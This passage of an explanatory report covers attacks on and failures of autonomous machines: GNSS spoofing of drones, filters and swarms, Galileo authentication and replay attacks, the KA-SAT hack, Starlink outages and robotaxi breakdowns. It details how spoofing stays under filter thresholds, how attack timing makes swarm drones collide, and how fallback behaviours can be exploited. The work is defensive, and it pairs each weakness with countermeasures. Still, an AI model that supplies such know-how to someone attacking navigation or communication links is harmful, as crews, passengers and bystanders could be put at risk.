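This is well below the limit, so the filter accepts every reading. After a minute, the false position is 30 metres from the true one, and the estimate, which trails the false position by 2 metres, is 28 metres wrong. If the drone is hovering freely, its autopilot corrects for the apparent movement by flying 28 metres the other way.

The fastest drift that never triggers this check is the gain times the limit, or 1.8 metres per second, which would put the estimate about 100 metres off in a minute. A lower limit would slow this drift, but the filter would then discard more genuine readings where buildings reflect the signals. A lower gain would also slow it, but the filter would then correct the inertial unit's own errors more slowly.

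Adding an independent sensor changes the result but does not always improve it. If the drone also has a camera that recognises landmarks and correctly measures the drone's position, the filter corrects its prediction with both sensors at once and applies the 9-metre limit to each.

| Filter design | First alarm | Error in the estimate just before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS gain 0.2, no camera | None | No alarm; 28 m after a minute |
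| GNSS gain 0.05, no camera | GNSS rejected after 45 s | 13 m |
| GNSS gain 0.2, camera gain 0.2 | GNSS rejected after 34 s | 8 m |
| GNSS gain 0.3, camera gain 0.1 | Camera rejected after 27 s | 9 m |
| Equal gains of 0.2, plus a direct comparison of the two sensors | Disagreement found after 19 s | 4 m |

If GNSS and the camera have equal gains, the camera keeps the estimate from fully following the false position, and the gap between the two widens until the filter rejects GNSS. The camera then brings the error below a metre within about ten seconds. If GNSS has three times the camera's gain, the estimate follows the false position closely, and the filter rejects the correct camera data instead. Comparing the two sensors directly detects the problem sooner whatever the gains, but does not show which sensor is wrong. The drone needs a third source or a rule for such cases, such as slowing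 down or landing.

A second satellite system is a poor substitute for the camera, because an attacker can interfere with both satellite systems at once. According to RNTF, jamming in the Estonian recordings affected all GNSS signals across three frequency bands.

### The drone captures of 2012

Researchers at the University of Texas showed that spoofing works on a real aircraft, in tests described in *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012). Six months before the tests, Iran had captured an American surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer had claimed that his side jammed its command link and then spoofed its GPS. The researchers considered the claim highly questionable because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, though some experts speculated that jamming those signals might have made it switch to civil ones. The incident raised the question of how hard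 it would be to spoof a drone that relied on civil GPS from the start.

The US Department of Homeland Security invited the team to test this at White Sands Missile Range on 19 June 2012. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about 1.5 metres long, in its standard configuration. Police forces used drones of this type. It hovered about 18 metres above the ground while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away. The false signals were at first closely aligned with the genuine ones, so the receiver switched to them without an obvious break. The researchers then gradually changed the position and speed that the signals implied.

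In the most dramatic tests, the false signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot flew it down. A safety pilot was ready to take over.

False GPS data misled the drone about its height, although the drone took its vertical position from an altimeter and ignored the height from GPS. Its filter still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict where the drone would be next, and the false speed pulled the height estimate away from the altimeter reading. A sensor therefore protects an estimate only if false data cannot reach that estimate through another input.

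The experiments showed that an attacker could control the drone in three dimensions for a short time, but not that they could fly it wherever they liked. For fine control, an attacker has to know the drone's true position to within metres in real time, model how its autopilot will react and estimate its intended destination. Making it crash is much easier. The team estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build such a spoofer from scratch within a year, and that an off-the-shelf signal simulator could also disrupt a drone's navigation, though less smoothly.

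The researchers recommended spoof-resistant navigation for non-recreational drones above 18 pounds (8 kilograms) in US airspace. A system would pass if it detected or was unaffected by each of four standard attacks. The rule would not have covered the Hornet Mini, the drone they had captured, because it weighed only about 10 pounds.

Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) later looked more closely at what full control of a drone requires, analysing the theory and practice of capture in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*. In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues found that knowledge of how drones react to spoofing in real surroundings was still limited, particularly when the drones also navigate by camera.

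### A slow drift and a learned navigator

The drones in these early experiments followed simple commands such as holding a position. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) studies a drone steered by a neural network trained through reinforcement learning. The network receives a depth image, which shows how far away everything in view is, and the distance and direction to the destination. It outputs a speed and a turn. The distance and direction to the destination depend on the drone's estimated position, so an attacker can change them by spoofing GPS, without touching the camera.

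The researchers first measured how far false GPS data could shift the position estimate in PX4, a widely used autopilot program. PX4 divides the difference between a GPS reading and its own estimate by the largest difference it allows, and rejects the reading if the result exceeds 1. In simulation, the false data moved the estimate by about 1 metre per second while this ratio stayed below 0.2. The paper gives two values for the size of each step, one ten times the other. The smaller value matches the plotted result, which shows a gap of about 39 metres after 35 seconds.

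They then trained a navigation network in another simulator and allowed the attacker to shift the network's position input by at most 0.1 metres every 0.1 seconds. An obstacle stood 100 metres ahead, and the destination was 150 metres ahead, either directly behind the obstacle or 30 metres to the side. The drone flew round the obstacle when there was no attack, but under attack it hit the obstacle in both layouts, even though its depth images stayed accurate.

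Jung and colleagues attribute this to how the network combines its inputs. The same layers handle avoiding obstacles and reaching the destination, and they receive the position data directly, while the image first passes through many other layers. The drone can therefore react differently to the same view of an obstacle if its destination appears to have moved. This explanation is plausible, but they did not run the same attack on a hand-written planner, which might also have failed. A separate safety layer that stops the drone whenever the depth image shows something too close would not depend on the position estimate.

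The evidence is thin because the paper shows individual flights without a success rate, and the filter and the network never ran together. The attacker also needs to track the drone's true position by radar or by eye, as in the Texas experiments.

### How one drone's false position makes another crash

In a swarm, a false satellite signal received by one drone can cause another to crash. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) developed *SwarmFuzz* to search for such cases in simulation before a swarm flies. Each drone broadcasts its position and calculates its movement by adding three components: one towards the destination, one away from obstacles and other drones, and one towards the rest of the group if it has strayed too far.

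In one example, five drones fly towards a destination, and the fifth is about to pass an obstacle on the right. The attacker spoofs the fourth drone, which drifts to the right. The gap between the two drones grows, so the fifth drone's software increases its pull towards the fourth. This pull outweighs the push away from the obstacle, so the fifth drone flies into the obstacle. The fourth drone hits nothing, which makes it hard to identify as the cause.

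An attack causes a collision only if it lasts the right length of time. If it is too short, the victim still passes the obstacle on its original side, and if it is too long, the victim passes on the other side. The 2023 program, now called SwarmFuzzGraph, first ranks pairs of drones by how strongly one influences the other, using PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. It then adjusts the attack's start and duration to bring the victim closer to the obstacle, repeating the simulated mission until it finds a collision or runs out of attempts.

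*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, a newer version from June 2026 by Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, adds SwarmFuzzBinary, which does not need a model of which drones influence which others. For each pair of drones, it runs the mission once without an attack and once with the longest possible attack. If the victim passes the obstacle on opposite sides in the two runs, it repeatedly halves the range of attack durations until it finds one that causes a collision.

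The researchers tested two published methods of swarm control. The Vicsek algorithm, which its developers have flown on 30 real drones, prioritizes keeping formation, while the Olfati-Saber algorithm prioritizes avoiding collisions. The Vicsek missions had one obstacle and the Olfati-Saber missions had 14. The team ran 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and false offset. None of these missions had a collision when run without an attack. The table shows the share of missions in which a program found at least one successful attack.

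| Swarm control and search program | False offset | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzGraph | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzGraph | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzBinary | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzBinary | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber, SwarmFuzzBinary | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber, SwarmFuzzBinary | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

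SwarmFuzzGraph found no successful attacks against the Olfati-Saber algorithm, so one search program's failure to find an attack is weak evidence that a swarm is safe. Larger swarms were more vulnerable because they were denser and left each drone less room to avoid a collision.

Giving priority to collision avoidance did not protect the swarm. Attacks on it needed to last only 1.15 seconds on average, compared with 8 seconds for Vicsek. The Olfati-Saber algorithm lets a drone stop in front of an obstacle. In one case, a false position drew a drone towards an obstacle. It stopped there with other drones around it, and another drone flew into it. In another, two drones collided because one crossed the other's path while going round an obstacle. The success rates also include missions in which a drone stopped making progress.

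These percentages show how often the program found a combination that worked when it could replay the same mission many times from the same starting positions, not how likely a real attack is to succeed. For five Vicsek drones and a 10-metre offset, the rate fell from 49% to 8% when the team chose the drones and the timing at random, even with up to 20 attempts for each choice of drones. A real attacker gets one attempt, and would need to know the control algorithm, the route and the obstacle's position in advance.

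The attacker would also have to mislead one drone without affecting the others. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a carefully weakened signal does not affect receivers 2 metres away, but the attacker would have to keep it aimed at a moving drone. A stronger signal would reach the whole swarm, and every drone would calculate the same position. A control program that spaces drones by their GPS positions could not then calculate the distances between them correctly. *Breaking the Formation*, published by Inside GNSS, examines drones that spread out evenly over an area and warns that spoofing could make a swarm collide and collapse, or move it off course.

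The simulation also made the attack easier because it added the full offset to the GPS reading at once, and the control programs relied on GPS alone to avoid collisions. In the filter example, a sudden 5-metre offset would be accepted because it is within the 9-metre limit, but it would move the estimate by only 1 metre after one second and 4.2 metres after eight seconds. A filter that slow would probably weaken the one-second attacks more than the eight-second ones. Real filters usually update more often, so only a test on actual drones could show how much protection they give.

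Encrypting the drones' messages does not help, because the spoofed drone itself calculates and sends the false position. Voting among the drones does not help either, because they all receive the same false position. Yao and colleagues recommend checking GPS against other sensors and tuning the control program to tolerate position errors. Measuring the distance between drones directly, for example by radio or camera, would check the quantity that the control program uses. If the fourth drone in the example reported a growing gap but the fifth measured a different one, the fifth could ignore the report and keep clear of the obstacle.

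Research on defending drone swarms against spoofed satellite navigation signals is less advanced than research on defending single drones, according to *A survey on GNSS spoofing attacks on UAV swarms* by Abima, Bashir and colleagues.

### Authenticating the navigation message

In 2012, the Texas team also recommended adding a cryptographic signature to civil satellite signals, either in the navigation message or in the spreading code. Galileo now has a signature in its navigation message and is testing one in its spreading code.

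Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) became operational on 24 July 2025. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) calls it the first service of its kind for any satellite navigation system. It is free, covers almost the whole world, and often requires only a software change in the receiver.

With OSNMA, a Galileo satellite sends its navigation data with a short tag, calculated from the data and a key that is still secret. About half a minute later, the satellite broadcasts the key, and the receiver uses it to recalculate the tag. If the two tags match, the data came from Galileo and nobody has changed it. An attacker who learns the key from the broadcast can't use it to forge data, because receivers accept only tags that arrived before the key was released.

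The receiver also has to check that the key is genuine. The keys form a chain in which a one-way function turns each key into the one released before it. Anyone can check a new key against an older one, but nobody can use it to calculate the next one. A conventional digital signature protects the start of the chain, and receivers check it with a public key from the European GNSS Service Centre. The receiver's clock must be roughly right, or an attacker could present a key that has already been released as one that is still secret.

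In field tests in Norway, receivers with OSNMA distinguished genuine navigation messages from altered ones. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has had to carry an OSNMA-equipped tachograph, a device that records driving times, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). OSNMA's operators also plan to authenticate GPS navigation data.

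The authentication tag protects the content of a satellite's message but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. An attacker can copy genuine messages with their valid tags and retransmit them with a different delay for each satellite. The receiver then gets authentic orbit data but calculates the wrong distances. A delay of 0.1 microseconds adds 30 metres to a calculated distance.

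Jamming can also interrupt authentication without any spoofing. In the Finnish measurements, the interference was too weak to make the receiver lose the satellites completely, but OSNMA checks failed for some satellites and authentication was available less often. The receiver can complete a check only if the signal is clear enough to decode every part of the tag and key. Designers therefore have to decide whether a drone should use a position it can no longer authenticate. Refusing the position makes it easier for a jammer to disable the drone's navigation, but accepting it lets an attacker use mild jamming to remove the protection before spoofing begins.

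### Authenticating the signal's travel time

Galileo's Signal Authentication Service (SAS) protects the distance measurement by encrypting a spreading code so that a spoofer cannot know it in advance and imitate it. It is hard to let millions of ordinary receivers use the code without giving each one a secret that an attacker could extract.

Ramírez, Cancela and colleagues explain in *Looking into the Galileo Signal Authentication Service* how SAS avoids this. A server encrypts and publishes future sections of the code, and the receiver downloads them before a journey. During the journey, the receiver records short samples of the satellite signal. The satellites later broadcast the OSNMA key that decrypts the matching section of code. The receiver then finds that section in its recording, which shows when the signal arrived and therefore how far away the satellite was. It compares this distance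 with the one from the ordinary open signal and accepts the ordinary measurement if the difference is small enough.

In June 2025, the team tested the whole process with one satellite, which transmitted the encrypted signal for 96 minutes. A standard receiver lost that signal, as expected, while the prototype kept measuring its distance from the satellite.

A receiver needs more than one satellite to calculate its position. On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites transmitted encrypted signals for two hours, and receivers in the Netherlands and on the Norwegian island of Andøya used them to calculate their positions. The Norwegian receivers were at Jammertest, an annual event where the authorities broadcast jamming and spoofing signals. The EU's space agency, EUSPA, describes the result in *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service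 (SAS)* (2026) as the first civil position with both the navigation data and the distances to the satellites authenticated.

ESA reported that the service worked under spoofing, but gave no figures for accuracy or for how many attacks it withstood. The agencies plan to validate the service in 2027 before declaring it operational.

The check can detect spoofing only after it has begun, and this delay matters more to a drone than to a ship. In the June 2025 test, the receiver took a sample every 30 seconds and checked it with a key that arrived in the following 30-second block. If spoofing began just after one sample, the receiver might not detect it for about a minute. In the filter example, the estimate would be 28 metres wrong by then. More frequent samples and a shorter key delay would let the receiver detect spoofing sooner, but the drone would still need other sensors until then.

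Rebroadcasting also remains a problem, because the attacker retransmits the genuine encrypted signal without needing to know the code. The copy always arrives later than the original. If the attacker's equipment adds 300 metres to the signal's path, the delay is one microsecond, and a receiver with an accurate clock may notice the sudden jump in time. The receiver can also search its recording for the earliest copy of the code, which should be the direct signal. Ramírez and colleagues included some checks for replayed signals in their prototype but left this search for later work. An attacker could still hide the direct signal by jamming it.

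### Stronger signals from low orbit

Authentication does not help when jamming keeps a receiver from picking up the signal. Satellites in low orbit can make jamming harder because their signals reach the ground with more power. Cockfield (2026) reports in *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale* that signals from Xona's test satellite, Pulsar-0, are about 100 times stronger than those of standard GNSS. In open terrain, a jammer would have a tenth of the range against such a signal that it has against standard GNSS, and would cover a hundredth of the area.

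A stronger signal from a low-orbit satellite also raises the power that a spoofer needs, but a spoofer close to a drone can still overpower a signal sent from hundreds of kilometres away. Signal strength does not prove who sent the signal, so low-orbit signals need authentication too.

ESA is testing its own low-orbit navigation satellites, called Celeste, at an altitude of about 510 kilometres, according to Inside Telecom's *ESA Launches Celeste Satellites, Hardens Galileo Network Against Electronic Warfare*. Both demonstration satellites passed over Jammertest in September 2026, and preliminary results show that receivers picked up their signals despite interference. But two satellites cannot provide continuous positioning, because a receiver normally needs four in view at once and a satellite in such a low orbit crosses the sky in minutes.

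## Attacks on and failures of satellite communication links

Communication satellites carry data in both directions, unlike navigation satellites, which only broadcast. An operator can use them to monitor and command a boat, drone or wind turbine that is out of range of mobile phone masts. If the link fails, the machine has only its last instructions and its own sensors to rely on.

### The chain from machine to operator

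A boat's position report goes to its terminal, an antenna with a modem. The terminal transmits the report to a satellite, which relays it to a ground station. The provider's network then carries it to the operator. Commands follow the reverse route. A management system on the ground controls which modems may connect and can change their settings remotely.

An attacker can disrupt a satellite link without attacking the satellite itself. Someone who controls the system that manages the modems can disconnect thousands of them at once, and someone near a terminal can jam it. *Wireless Signal Injection Attacks on VSAT Satellite Modems* (Bisping, Willbold and colleagues, 2024) examines how attackers can also send false signals to a modem by radio.

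The link works only when the terminal, satellite, ground station, management system and control room all work. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the link works 0.999^5, or about 99.5%, of the time and is down for about 44 hours a year.

### The attack on KA-SAT

The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband to Europe and parts of the Middle East. In February 2022 the American company Viasat owned the satellite, but another company, Skylogic, still ran the ground network, and independent distributors sold the service. The network served 110,000 to 120,000 modems, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*, a report on a 2023 talk by Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca.

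On the evening of 23 February, an attacker repeatedly tried to log in to a virtual private network (VPN) that gave administrators remote access to the ground network. Hours later, the attacker found a credential that worked. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) attributes the break-in to a misconfigured VPN device. The attacker then reached the part of the network that manages the modems and sent commands to a large number of them at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory, so the modems could no longer connect.

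These were legitimate management commands sent from the trusted management network, so checking only the sender would probably not have stopped them. The attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems, more than a third of the network. It did not damage the satellite or the modems' electronics. A factory reset could restore a modem, but replacing it was often quicker, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones by the end of March.

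A second attack made recovery harder. Modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with malicious traffic at 03:02 UTC on 24 February, a little over an hour before large numbers of modems across Europe went offline. At one point, Viasat's servers received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, and any modem that lost its connection could not rejoin. When Viasat blocked the flood, the attackers switched to keeping specific terminals offline, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*.

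Accounts differ on how the destructive commands reached the modems. The Record reports that the attackers used a server that delivered software updates. Viasat said in 2022 that it had no evidence that anyone had misused its normal update process. Stricter checks on updates would have helped only if the attackers used the update server, but a limit on how many modems one administrator can change in an hour would have slowed the attack either way. Colaluca said that better basic security could probably have prevented the less sophisticated part of the attack.

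In May 2022, the United Kingdom, the European Union, the United States and other allies blamed Russia for the cyberattack (UK government, *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged Russia "almost certainly responsible" and believed that the Ukrainian military was the main target (Wired-Gov, *Russia behind cyber attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*, 2022).

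### Wind turbines without supervision

The attack also cut the satellite link to 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. The turbines were in central Europe and could together generate 11 gigawatts. The Record reported that they malfunctioned, but Enercon said in a statement published by the trade site Evwind that they kept running in automatic mode and producing electricity.

Enercon's service staff could no longer monitor the turbines or reset them remotely after a fault, so a team had to visit each one that stopped. Grid operators could still reduce the turbines' output if the grid became unstable, because their access did not depend on the failed link.

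Machines left unsupervised for a long time can gradually stop working. Suppose, for illustration, that each turbine has a 1% chance per day of a fault that requires a reset. On the first day, 58 of the 5,800 turbines would stop. If nobody visited them, about a quarter would be stopped after four weeks.

On 22 March, 26 days after the attack, 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. By 19 April, Enercon had reconnected more than 95% of the affected turbines, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. Viasat did not know that a large wind farm relied on its service, so it could not have warned the owner or given the site priority.

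A turbine can run without supervision because it stays in one place and its task rarely changes, but a moving machine may need new instructions within minutes.

### The US Navy's stranded boats

In August 2025, a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, interrupted a US Navy test off California. A network failure, not an attack, caused the outage. About two dozen uncrewed boats lost contact with their operators and floated in place for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based on internal Navy documents. Starlink had close to 10,000 satellites when Reuters published the report, so it could cope with losing many of them, but not with a fault that affected them all.

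The Navy already had trouble with Starlink in April 2025, when it tested uncrewed boats and flying drones together. Controlling so many vehicles took a lot of data, and the connection became unreliable. The Navy wrote in its safety report that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". It also found faults in radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. In the weeks before the August outage, Starlink connections dropped intermittently during another series of tests, and the cause was not immediately clear.

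An overloaded link can be dangerous even if it never breaks. Suppose six boats each send 4 megabits of video per second over a shared link that carries 20. The excess is 4 megabits per second, so after 30 seconds 120 megabits are waiting, which the link needs six seconds to send. If the system sends everything in order, the operator sees each boat where it was six seconds ago. A boat travelling at 15 metres per second has moved 90 metres since then. Lowering the video quality or dropping old frames would keep the picture current, but with less detail.

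Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that Starlink's wide coverage is worth the risk of an outage. That position is easier to defend for a test than for a boat in a busy shipping lane, where the danger depends on what the boat does after it loses contact.

### What to do when the link is lost

A machine that loses its link can stop, hold its position, return to base or continue its mission. None of these is always safe, and an attacker who knows in advance which response the machine will use can plan an attack based on it.

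| Fallback behaviour | Main danger | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A boat drifts, a car may block the road, and a drone has to land wherever it is | Cut the link where a stationary machine is in the way or easy to capture |
| Hold position | The machine uses up its fuel or battery and needs to know where it is | Keep the link down until the energy runs out, or falsify the position |
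| Return to base | The route may no longer be safe | Wait along the route, or follow the machine to its base |
| Continue the mission | Nobody can correct a mistake or cancel an outdated order | Cut the link just before the operator would have called the machine back |

A boat with its engine off in a current of half a metre per second drifts 1.8 kilometres in an hour. To hold position, it has to run its engine and correct for the current, usually with satellite navigation, which an attacker may be able to spoof.

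The best choice also depends on how long the outage will last, which the machine cannot predict at the start. A drone with 30 minutes of battery left that needs 10 minutes to fly home and 5 in reserve can wait for 15 minutes at most. It could not have waited out the Navy's outage, but a boat with a day's fuel could have. Designers can combine the options so that a drone continues through a gap of a few seconds, holds position if the outage lasts longer, and flies home while it still has enough battery.

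This fallback plan works well for accidental outages, which usually end at times unrelated to the machine's timetable. But an attacker can deliberately prolong an outage, as happened in the second attack on KA-SAT. Varying the fallback at random would make the machine harder to ambush, but also harder for nearby ships and aircraft to avoid. A reasonable compromise would be to vary only the return route or the waiting place, within limits that traffic controllers know.

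Continuing to operate after losing the satellite link is safer if the machine can detect and avoid obstacles without help. But a learned controller trained only with a working link may perform worse without one, so training and testing should include link losses.

### When a second link helps

A second link helps most if it has little in common with the first. After the KA-SAT attack, some wind farms restored contact through mobile phone networks instead of waiting for new satellite modems, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. The mobile connection used different radio equipment and a different management system, so the attackers could not use their access to KA-SAT's ground network to control it.

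If the two links fail independently and each is down 0.5% of the time, as in the earlier figures, both are down together 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.0025%, of the time. That is about 13 minutes a year, compared with 44 hours for one link.

If both links use the same management system, a failure in that system cuts both at once. At 99.9% availability, the system is down for almost nine hours a year, and a second link does not reduce that time. If each link depends on five parts with this availability and one of them is shared, both links are down together for about 40 times as long as they would be if they were independent.

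Parts shared by several communication links are easy to overlook. Two links may have separate antennas but use the same router on the boat, or end in the same control room. A phone mast in a remote area may depend on a satellite. Listing suppliers is not enough to find these dependencies, because a supplier may rely on another company that the operator has never dealt with. A more reliable test is to switch off one part at a time and check which links still work.

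The second link also has to carry enough data. If the main link carries video from twenty boats and the backup can carry only short messages, operators can still order the boats to stop or return, but cannot steer them by camera. The short commands matter most for safety. Both links need equally strong authentication because of the redundancy paradox described earlier.

### The speed limits of 2026

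A link can also fail because of a decision by its provider or a government. Marine Link notes that Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had unexpectedly switched off Starlink access to Ukrainian troops who were trying to retake territory. Early in 2026, a speed limit took effect for Starlink terminals in the war zone, after Russian forces had used terminals on attack drones. Ordinary terminals lost their connection at an average of just over 70 km/h, while special military accounts were exempt, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments and armed forces.

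On 14 October, Ukrainian drones with these exempt accounts began to lose their connections too. Reports over the next two days gave speeds from 60 to 161 km/h at which drones lost their connections. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* describes Ukrainian reports of drones stopping in mid-flight and falling.

The cause is disputed. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that SpaceX had denied any restrictions and blamed a technical issue, but he did not believe this explanation.

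Ukraine's defence minister later said that Starshield had regained its speed (RFE/RL, *Starlink Speed Restored, Says Ukrainian Defense Minister*). But by mid-November, two soldiers said that a limit of 160 km/h was in place (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). Interceptor drones lost contact with their operators above that speed, so they could not keep up with Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Many of these interceptors rely on a human pilot, so they depend on the link more than a fully autonomous machine would.

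A speed limit on a satellite terminal is hard to detect before a mission, because the terminal works normally on the ground and in slow flight. An interceptor could restore the link by slowing down, but it would then lose its target. Designers therefore have to test a machine at full speed, during its actual task, to learn how it copes with a lost link.

Starlink would have been a poor backup for Starshield on a drone over Ukraine. Starshield uses Starlink's satellites, so a fault in the satellite network can disable both services, and ordinary Starlink accounts had an even lower speed limit.

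By December 2026, Ukraine was finding ways to work around Starlink, and its NATO allies wanted their own systems (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026). Russia was already using its new Rassvet satellites for military communications over Ukraine, according to Ukrainian military intelligence (Flynn, 2026). A country with its own satellites no longer needs a foreign government's permission to use them, but it still has to protect the management network on the ground, which is where the KA-SAT attackers got in.

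## Robotaxi fleets that depend on a central service

A robotaxi steers and brakes on its own, but every car in a fleet relies on the same servers and remote staff. A server fault or a surge in requests to the staff can stop many cars at once. Such a surge stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco in December 2025. In March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan, for reasons still undisclosed. There is no public evidence that either failure was an attack.

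### What the car decides and what it asks

A robotaxi uses its onboard computers to perceive the road, plan its path and brake, while the operator's servers assign passengers, supply maps and call cars back to the depot. A car that loses its connection to these servers gets no new trips and cannot send a request for help.

When a car's software is not confident enough to resolve a situation, it sends a request for advice to the remote assistance staff described earlier. Waymo says these workers do not steer or drive its cars. Only its Event Response Team, a US-based group that handles crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

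The cars can reject advice, which limits what an attacker could do with a stolen staff account. In the Senate inquiry mentioned earlier, every company said that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) replied that a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

Sometimes the car already has a plan and only needs a person to confirm it. If nobody answers, the car stays where it is, so the number of staff on duty limits how many cars can move.

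### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion.

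Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, that some signals failed as early as noon but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. According to the filing, requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m. At 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking cars or calling them back to the depot.

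Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted under state rules as needing outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Somebody had to retrieve the car in the remaining stops, of which there were at most 64. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and by other drivers, so it overstates how many happened because of dark traffic signals.

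*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another incident delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. The city says that its staff were too busy with the emergency to record every incident, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

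Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending rides prevents new trips but does not free cars that are already waiting.

The emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo to ask it to move cars. Their dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and said that the surge in cars' requests for help had also delayed answers on the hotline.

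Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. But the cars' software also contributed, because it determined when they requested confirmation. Waymo had introduced these checks during its early deployment and acknowledged after the blackout that it needed to adapt them to its current scale.

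### How a small shortfall becomes a long queue

An example with invented figures shows how a help centre can fall behind. Suppose 1,000 cars each reach a traffic light that has lost power every five minutes, or 200 cars a minute across the fleet. If 5% of them ask for help, staff receive ten requests a minute. Eight workers who each take one minute per request can answer only eight a minute, so the queue grows by two cars a minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next car to join will wait about seven and a half minutes.

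| Change to the example | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 60 |
| Each answer takes 90 seconds | 10 | 5.3 | 140 |
| 2,000 cars, same staff | 20 | 8 | 360 |
| 12 workers | 10 | 12 | No lasting queue |
| Cars ask at 3% of crossings | 6 | 8 | No lasting queue |

The table slightly overstates the queues, because a waiting car reaches no new signals. In the original example, about 52 cars would be waiting after half an hour instead of 60. The queue would stop growing at 200 cars, when the 800 still moving would send only eight requests a minute. By then each request would wait 25 minutes for an answer.

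Waymo's changes since the blackout address the request rate. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. It also has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The alert matters because a queue takes time to clear. If the operator in the example takes half an hour to cut the request rate to 3%, staff will need another half hour to clear the 60 waiting cars.

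The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, noticed in images of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that operators may have poor systems for prioritizing requests when there are more than staff can handle. If one car is blocking ten others, answering the ten first doesn't clear the jam.

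### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan is the largest market for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. More than 1,000 of its cars operate there, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, police began receiving reports that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

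Police said in a statement that numerous cars had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move. They gave a "system failure" as the preliminary cause and reported no injuries. The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic police officer in a video, not from the statement (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026).

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road when his car stopped. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. His 20-minute trip took almost two hours. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause, according to Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

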